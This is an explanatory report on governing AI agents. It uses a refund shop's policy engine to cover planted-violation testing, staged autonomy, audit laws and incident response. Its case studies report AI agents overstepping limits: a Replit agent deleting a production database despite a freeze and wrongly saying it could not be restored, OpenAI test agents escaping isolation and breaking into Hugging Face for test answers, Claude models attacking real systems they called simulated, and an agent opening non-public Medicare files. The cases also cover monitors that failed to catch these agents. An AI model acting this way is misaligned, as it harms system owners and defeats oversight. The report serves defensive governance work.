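The right row depends on what the engine replaces and how much harm a miss would do. It takes only 29 plantings to show that the engine does better than reviewers who miss 40%. A company whose agent makes $75,000 payments would want the last row.

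A good engine can still fail a test that allows no misses. An engine that misses 0.1% of violations would fail the 299-refund test about a quarter of the time, but would fail the 473-refund test, which allows one miss, only 8% of the time. The extra refunds are worth planting if a failed test would delay the project by a month.

The shop has to choose the number of planted refunds and the permitted misses before the test, and count failed attempts. An engine that misses 1% of such refunds passes the 299-refund test one time in 20. A team that makes a cosmetic change after each failure and tries again therefore has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

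Replaying 2,995 refunds in a test copy takes about 30 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, but tests only the engine. Planting them in the live queue also tests the route to the payment service, but at ten a day, 299 take a month and 2,995 take ten months. The shop can use replays to test the rules and plant fewer refunds in the live queue to test the route.

### Violations unlike the planted ones

The calculation assumes that the planted violations are a fair sample of the real ones. If the shop plants the same unapproved $640 refund 299 times, a fixed rule produces the same result each time, so the shop learns no more than it would from one trial.

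The shop also can't assume the overall result holds for each type of fraud. If it plants about 60 violations of each of five types and the engine catches them all, the miss rate for any one type could still be almost 5%.

New types of fraud are a bigger problem. Suppose 10% of real violations are of a type that nobody planted, and the engine misses all of them. Its overall miss rate could then be almost 11%, even though the test supports a claim of under 1%. A larger sample of the familiar types wouldn't help.

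Past fraud cases are good test cases to plant, as are the refunds that only the reviewers stopped in the parallel run. An outsider should invent others and keep them secret from the developers, as with the audit's planted cases, because the people who wrote the rules will tend to think of violations that the rules already cover.

Planted violations can't reveal over-blocking, so the shop also has to set a maximum false-block rate and check it against the parallel run.

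### Handing over in steps

The first decisions to hand over should be those where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Hydari and colleagues propose a traffic-light scheme for this. Green actions, such as routing support tickets, run without approval. Yellow actions, such as scheduling supplier payments, run within registered limits on the amount and the supplier's identity. Outside those limits, the agent may only propose them. Red actions, such as writing to a production database, need a person's authorisation by default.

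For the refund shop, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the engine decides alone | Refunds a day | Most that one hour of total failure could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | Nothing | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Refunds up to $50 | 600 | $1,250 |
| 2 | Refunds up to $200 | 1,400 | about $11,700 |
| 3 | Refunds up to $500 | 1,900 | about $39,600 |

The last column assumes that every refund in the hour is unwanted and as large as the limit allows. At every step, supervisors remain responsible for refunds above $500, and each day reviewers still inspect 100 randomly chosen refunds that have already been paid.

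Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe a similar progression for the agent itself. It starts with assisted agents, which only make recommendations, and continues through collaborative agents and supervised autonomy to governed autonomy, where agents work more independently within auditable limits. They argue that an agent should advance based on demonstrated reliability, not assumed readiness. They illustrate the framework with a customer-service email agent but don't present the example as an empirical evaluation.

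The engine's reliability at one step is only weak evidence that it will be reliable at the next. A fraudster has more reason to attack a $500 limit than a $50 one, so the engine may face cleverer attempts at step 3 than at step 1. Each step therefore needs its own tests with planted violations.

Before step 1, the shop should also write down which results will send the engine back a step. For example:

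- The engine allows a planted refund that a rule explicitly forbids.
- It stops more than 2% of acceptable refunds in a week.
- The payment provider's records show a refund that the engine never checked.

One miss is enough to meet the first condition because a fixed rule should catch every case it covers, so a miss is probably due to a fault. The 2% limit is a business choice. The engine stopped 5% in the parallel run, so it isn't ready for step 1. If the shop chose its conditions only after a bad week, a team that had spent months on the engine could probably find a reason to excuse the result.

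### Changes that reopen the test

The test result applies only to the system the shop tested. A new rule changes what the engine stops, and a new tool may give the agent a way around the engine. Replacing the agent's model can also make the result out of date, even if the engine stays the same, because the agent may start to make mistakes that the shop did not plant in the test.

Hydari and colleagues warn that a prompt or tool call may behave differently after an update to the model, its safety policy or a supplier's product. They recommend keeping a versioned set of critical and unusual test cases, rerunning it before each release, and going ahead only if the scores stay within preset thresholds. The shop should replace some of the cases each time, or its developers will gradually fit the rules to them.

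Soldani lists 63 releases of Claude Code that changed its documented behaviour. The revised edition of his handbook also corrects the first edition's account of deny rules, which block actions that the user or the organisation has forbidden. Code in a plugin can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, at least on installations with neither central management nor a business login. A user who tested a deny rule before installing such a plugin might wrongly assume that the rule still held afterwards.

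Soldani advises retesting important security controls every quarter, which is a long interval for a product that changes weekly. The shop should also retest them after every change it knows about, and plant a few violations every day in case it misses one.

### Autonomy that nobody approved

An agent can also gain autonomy without anyone testing the agent or even deciding to give it more autonomy. Joshi and colleagues describe this "authority creep" in financial firms. Their only cited source for it is Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, an article from the Responsible AI Institute.

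According to Saxena, payment agents began as decision support, flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. Firms then relaxed the confirmations because the system was reliable, raised the limits because the business case was clear, and connected new services because someone had approved a new use. Each change was reasonable by itself, but Saxena writes that "no one made the decision at all," and nobody revisited the approval given to the pilot eighteen months earlier.

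The evidence for this is thin. Saxena draws on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, doesn't say how many had the problem, and recommends the institute's own risk-classification tool. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call authority creep and unclear accountability the dominant failure modes in practice, a stronger claim than Saxena makes. The pattern is still plausible because it can arise without anyone being careless.

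Saxena proposes reclassifying an agent's risk whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially. But a series of small changes can avoid reclassification. If the shop raises its $500 limit by 20% four times, the limit reaches about $1,037, yet a rule that requires a new test after any increase above 25% never applies. The shop should instead compare each new limit with the last one it tested. The second increase, to $720, would then require a new test.

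Joshi and colleagues would make the limit a governed rule, so that a higher authority has to approve any increase. They consider a formal protocol for this an open problem in large systems where many departments write rules. A small shop can require one manager's signature. It can also have the approval expire after six months, so that someone has to review the agent's current powers and decide whether to renew them.

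### Mistakes in planned moves

Soldani's handbook has a five-level scale for organisations that adopt agents such as Claude Code, and it describes what typically goes wrong at each move between levels.

| Move | Typical mistake | Evidence that the move is real |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 (Unmanaged) to 1 (Visible) | Treating purchase records as a list of the agents in use | Status output from the machines themselves |
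| From 1 to 2 (Bounded) | Writing rules into the agent's instruction file, or deploying a central policy that a higher-priority one silently overrides | A test in which a rule blocks a forbidden action |
| From 2 to 3 (Evidenced) | Collecting logs that nobody reads, or using an AI reviewer that inherits the conversation it should judge independently | A trail from one instruction to every action it caused, and a named reviewer who isn't the author |
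| From 3 to 4 (Governed) | Allowing unattended agents because the feature exists, when no named person has accepted the risk | A register of approved agents with their owners, and an incident procedure that staff have practised |

The example of a central policy in the handbook's first edition didn't work as intended. It included a setting that restricts agents to approved servers for external tools, but no list of approved servers. With that combination, Claude Code admits every server. Anyone who had tried to connect an unapproved server would have noticed the problem.

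Soldani offers the scale as a planning aid and argues that Level 4 isn't the goal for every organisation. He thinks two researchers at Level 2 who check their work carefully before each release are better off than a big company at Level 3 that has never tested its deny rules. The example is slightly odd, because by the handbook's own criteria a company without a tested rule hasn't reached Level 2.

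The time needed to build the next level is a better argument for stopping at a lower one. A shop with 20 refunds a day can review them all in 30 minutes. If a policy engine took 200 hours to build and test, the shop would need 400 days to recover that time, even if the engine required no maintenance.

### Who can vouch for the controls

A manager who has to approve a move between levels needs to know who ran the test as well as what it found.

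| Who vouches | What they can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team that built the control | Detailed knowledge and quick retests | It may overlook the same cases in the test as in the rules |
| Internal audit | Access to the system and a report to the board | It belongs to the same company |
| An outside auditor | A judgement that customers and regulators can rely on more | The company usually pays, and may limit what the auditor sees |
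| A certification body, under ISO/IEC 42001 | A check of how the company manages AI in general | It may not test the particular control |

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Cheng and colleagues note that it and similar frameworks don't prescribe how to govern an agent's increasing autonomy while it runs. A certificate could therefore show that the shop has an orderly process for assessing AI risks, but not that its $500 limit holds a $640 refund.

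In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme criticises maturity models for recording what an organisation does but not who verified it. On OWASP's grid, a company that assessed itself can occupy the same cell as one that passed an independent attack test. Saleme compares this with SOC 2 reports on a company's controls, where a Type I report covers their design and a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period.

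Saleme also proposes five classes of evidence, each of which limits what an assessor may claim. For example, an assessor who sees a payment system refuse a request at the input stage may report the refusal, but may claim that the system enforces a limit only after checking what happens at settlement. Similarly, in the refund shop, a "deny" in the engine's log is weaker evidence than the payment provider's record that no money moved.

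These classes don't fully answer Saleme's question, because a company can collect the strongest class of evidence about itself. The shop should report both the evidence and who ran the test. For example, it could say that internal audit planted 299 unapproved refunds of five types between March and May, under version 14 of the rules, and that the payment provider's records show none of them were paid.

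### New audit laws

Recent US state laws deal with independent assurance, but none of the three below makes an ordinary shop have its refund agent audited.

| Law | Whom it regulates | What it requires | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier AI models | An independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | The state must set criteria for designating them | 1 January 2028 |
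| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check AI controls for compliance with state law | Registration and standards of independence | 1 January 2029 |

Under the Illinois act, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing the risks of its frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for that framework. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

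Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable frontier-AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a shift from documenting how a company manages AI risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The two types of SOC 2 report differ in roughly the same way.

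California's SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, so a shop could hire a designated auditor once the scheme exists. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. BSA, a software industry group, called even this voluntary scheme premature.

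From 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from offering, selling or conducting the audits it covers. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law. If the same definition applies under AB 1405, a private test of the shop's $500 limit probably wouldn't be covered. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

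The shop can borrow some of these terms for its own contract with an auditor. SB 813 lets the audited company pay market rates but doesn't let it make payment depend on the result, and it requires the auditor to reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The shop can also add the 12-month ban that California dropped.

The shop still needs such a contract even if it buys its model from an audited developer. An Illinois audit examines the developer's own risk framework, so it wouldn't reveal that the shop's refund agent has a second payment tool.

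## Responding when a control has failed

Suppose the shop's audit reveals the second payment tool by finding 50 refunds that never passed the policy engine. The audit withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, and people have to handle the rest of the response. They should work in a set order, because rushing the repair can destroy evidence, and the failure can recur if they restart too soon.

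### The order of work

| Step | In the refund shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Pause the agent, its queued tasks and any other agent that uses the second tool |
| 2. Withdraw its credentials | Cancel the second tool's key at the payment provider |
| 3. Establish what it touched | Compare the log with the provider's records, back to the day the developer connected the tool |
| 4. Repair the damage | Recover money that the shop didn't owe |
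| 5. Tell those affected | Contact the customers, the payment provider and, if personal data leaked, the regulator |
| 6. Find the control that was missing or failed | Ask why a payment key existed outside the enforcement point |
| 7. Decide at which level the agent may resume | Let it draft refunds for approval until the controls pass their tests again |

Someone must have the authority to stop the agent before anyone knows whether the alert is right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the company's agents broke into another company's systems, requires responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is false. At the shop's usual pace, about 42 more refunds would go out in that time. The shop can probably afford that, but an agent that can delete a customer database needs an automatic stop.

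Whoever stops an agent should preserve its working files and memory. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security team rebuilt an internal service that agents had misused, and the rebuild cleared the messages the agents had left there for each other. A shop that reinstalls its agent to resume refunds could lose similar evidence.

Stopping an agent does not disable its keys, so anyone who has copied them can still use them. The shop should therefore cancel every key the agent could read or create, as well as the one it normally used. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, describes this step in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After an intrusion, the company revoked the affected credentials and then began to replace others as a precaution.

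The log search should start from the last time the control was known to work, since the first alert may come long after the first violation. It should cover what the agent read as well as what it changed. A spreadsheet is enough for checking 50 refunds, but Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and AI models did in hours what would usually have taken days. Commercial models refused the work because the log contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

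Suppose the search shows that, of the 50 refunds, the engine would have allowed 44, four were above $500 with no approval, and two paid for orders the shop had already refunded. Only the two duplicates clearly need reversing. A supervisor should decide the four unapproved refunds on their merits, because a customer may be entitled to the money even though nobody approved the payment.

The shop shouldn't wait until the repair is finished to tell people. Notification is fifth on the list only because the shop first has to find out whom to tell. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The first notice can be incomplete if the shop states what it doesn't yet know.

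To find the control that failed, the investigators should ask why each level let the refunds through, which blaming the developer would not explain. They should ask why the tool had its own key, why nobody reviewed the developer's change, and how many refunds went out before the audit reacted.

Before the agent resumes, it must pass the same tests it had to pass before it first gained autonomy. Until then, people must do its work, but a shop that reassigned its reviewers after automating can't return to manual review overnight. It should plan in advance which refunds supervisors will handle first and how long the rest can wait.

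### A freeze that nothing enforced

The best-known failure at an ordinary company involved Replit's coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, including records of more than 1,200 executives.

Lemkin's instruction was the only control on the deletion, and nothing outside the model enforced it. He discovered the loss himself, apparently within a day. According to his public account, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. An organization in this position should test its backups rather than rely on what the agent says about them.

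Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the product would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both changes enforce limits in software, so the agent can't simply ignore them.

### Isolation without monitoring

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems, and it reduces their safeguards for these tests. In July 2026, agents in one such test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

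The main control was the isolation. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

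Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But those who led the security response in July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

That response began on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, then resumed the evaluations without establishing what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days.

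OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It has clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it wants severe alerts to eventually shut down runs automatically. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) also reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it.

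The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of misuse.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the decision on 5 July to open an incident, so outsiders have not reviewed the events that would be most useful to incident responders.

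After intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week.

### Breaches found in old records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and the partner that built the test environments had thought the environments had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

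Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went undetected for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar argues in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly concedes this, acknowledging that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

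The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because a Claude model was checking the work of other Claude models, it may have made some of the same mistakes.

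Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it should have relied less on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the incident that worries the company most because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

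Anthropic now has software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. Evaluations resumed under these conditions, but some higher-risk training environments stayed paused until people had reviewed them. In earlier checks of training environments, however, human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms.

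### The 88 days before the Medicare portal closed

During an internal test on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

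Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. It shows how long each stage took:

| Stage | What ended it | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knew, but the government didn't | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September | 29 days |
| The email went unread | The agency checked its inbox on 11 September | 1.5 days |
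| The agency investigated | It took the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone knew about the breach, so faster detection would have saved the most time. The 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", but the portal stayed online during that time with a weakness known to OpenAI but not to the portal's owner.

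Anthropic notified the affected organisations four days after it began its search. It later had to correct the number of incidents and its explanation. These corrections probably did the organisations little harm, and a quick notice with some errors is more useful than a complete one a month later.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems, and the agency checked that inbox once a day. A phone call to a named security contact, with a request to confirm receipt, could have saved another day and a half. The prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September, but this didn't delay the repair because the portal had already been offline for four days.

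The government agency's own controls failed to detect the breach too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will also examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

OpenAI has since added live monitoring of its models during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that this had let the company notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), which reports his evidence, also describes the Australian government's plan to make companies report such incidents immediately. The government's announcement gave no deadline in hours or days and didn't define when a model counts as out of control.

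### Two comparisons without AI agents

Software that applies rules can fail without any AI agent. From 2015, Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government could then demand repayment and leave the person to prove the debt wrong.

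The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned about its method, income averaging, before the launch. Recipients, welfare advocates and tribunal members then found the errors, but the government relied on the method until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. It later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. The commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

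The software applied the averaging rule as its designers intended, so testing whether it followed the rule would not have revealed the problem. More detection would hardly have helped either, because many people already knew about the fault and those with the authority to stop the scheme did not do so.

The other comparison is a faulty check at CrowdStrike, which sells security software for Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An automated validator had approved the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The validator checked the update as if the software would supply 21.

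Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read that field. Planting 299 refunds would likewise miss a fault in a rule if none of them used the faulty part.

Customers noticed immediately, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet installed it, but people had to repair many of the others by hand. The company has since added checks on the number of inputs, broader tests and gradual releases. A gradual release could have limited the damage even with the faulty validator. The shop limits its losses in the same way by first letting the engine decide only refunds up to $50.

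### Which level each case tests

The isolated environments in these cases had no policy engine, but they come closest to policy-driven control because they were meant to block actions before they happened.

| Case | Control in place | Who noticed, and when | Weakness by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | An instruction to the agent | The user, apparently within a day | Policy-driven control: nothing enforced the instruction |
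| Hugging Face, 2026 | Isolation, with reasoning monitors switched off | Hugging Face, within days, and OpenAI on 19 July | Policy-driven control: agents escaped. Self-enforcing auditing: not running. Manual review: people didn't act on early signs |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Isolation that a misconfiguration had left open | Anthropic, after up to seven months | Policy-driven control: nobody had verified the isolation. Self-enforcing auditing: largely absent |
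| Medicare, 2026 | Access limits on the portal | OpenAI, after about 54 days | Policy-driven control: the agent got past the limits. Self-enforcing auditing: no live alarm. Manual review: slow notification |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 (comparison) | Software applying an unlawful rule | Lawyers beforehand, then recipients and tribunals | Policy-driven control: wrong rule. Manual review: officials ignored warnings |
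| CrowdStrike, 2024 (comparison) | An automated validator | Customers, immediately | Policy-driven control: faulty check and no gradual release |

Policy-driven control appears in every row because the table lists only failures, and any unwanted action that gets through must have passed the preventive controls or met none. If a policy engine stops 10,000 bad refunds and misses one, only the miss is likely to become a public case. A table of failures will always make prevention look bad, so this one doesn't show that policy-driven control is the weakest level.

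### What the cases can't show about frequency

These cases are not a random sample. Three of the four cases with agents come from companies that were testing their own AI models without the usual safeguards, and a refund agent works under different conditions. The public also learns of a failure only if someone notices and discloses it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose. An ordinary shop that recovers 50 refunds has little reason to publish a report.

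The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found its first three because another company's disclosure prompted a search, and the fourth because it noticed a gap in that search. A rise in reports after July 2026 could therefore mean more incidents, more searching or both.

Anthropic's figures don't give a reliable general rate of incidents. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six were repeats of the same exercise, and all the incidents Anthropic found occurred in environments built by the same partner. The rate in another partner's environments could be much lower or much higher, and it would be almost no use for predicting incidents involving refunds.

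To estimate its agents' violation rate, an organisation needs to know how many actions they took, how many violations it found, and what share of violations its audit catches. Mandatory reporting would supply only the second number. The shop can get all three from its own records and planted violations. If its audit finds nine bypasses in a month of 60,000 refunds and catches 90% of the planted ones, the true number is probably about ten, or one in 6,000. This estimate assumes that real bypasses are as easy to find as planted ones.
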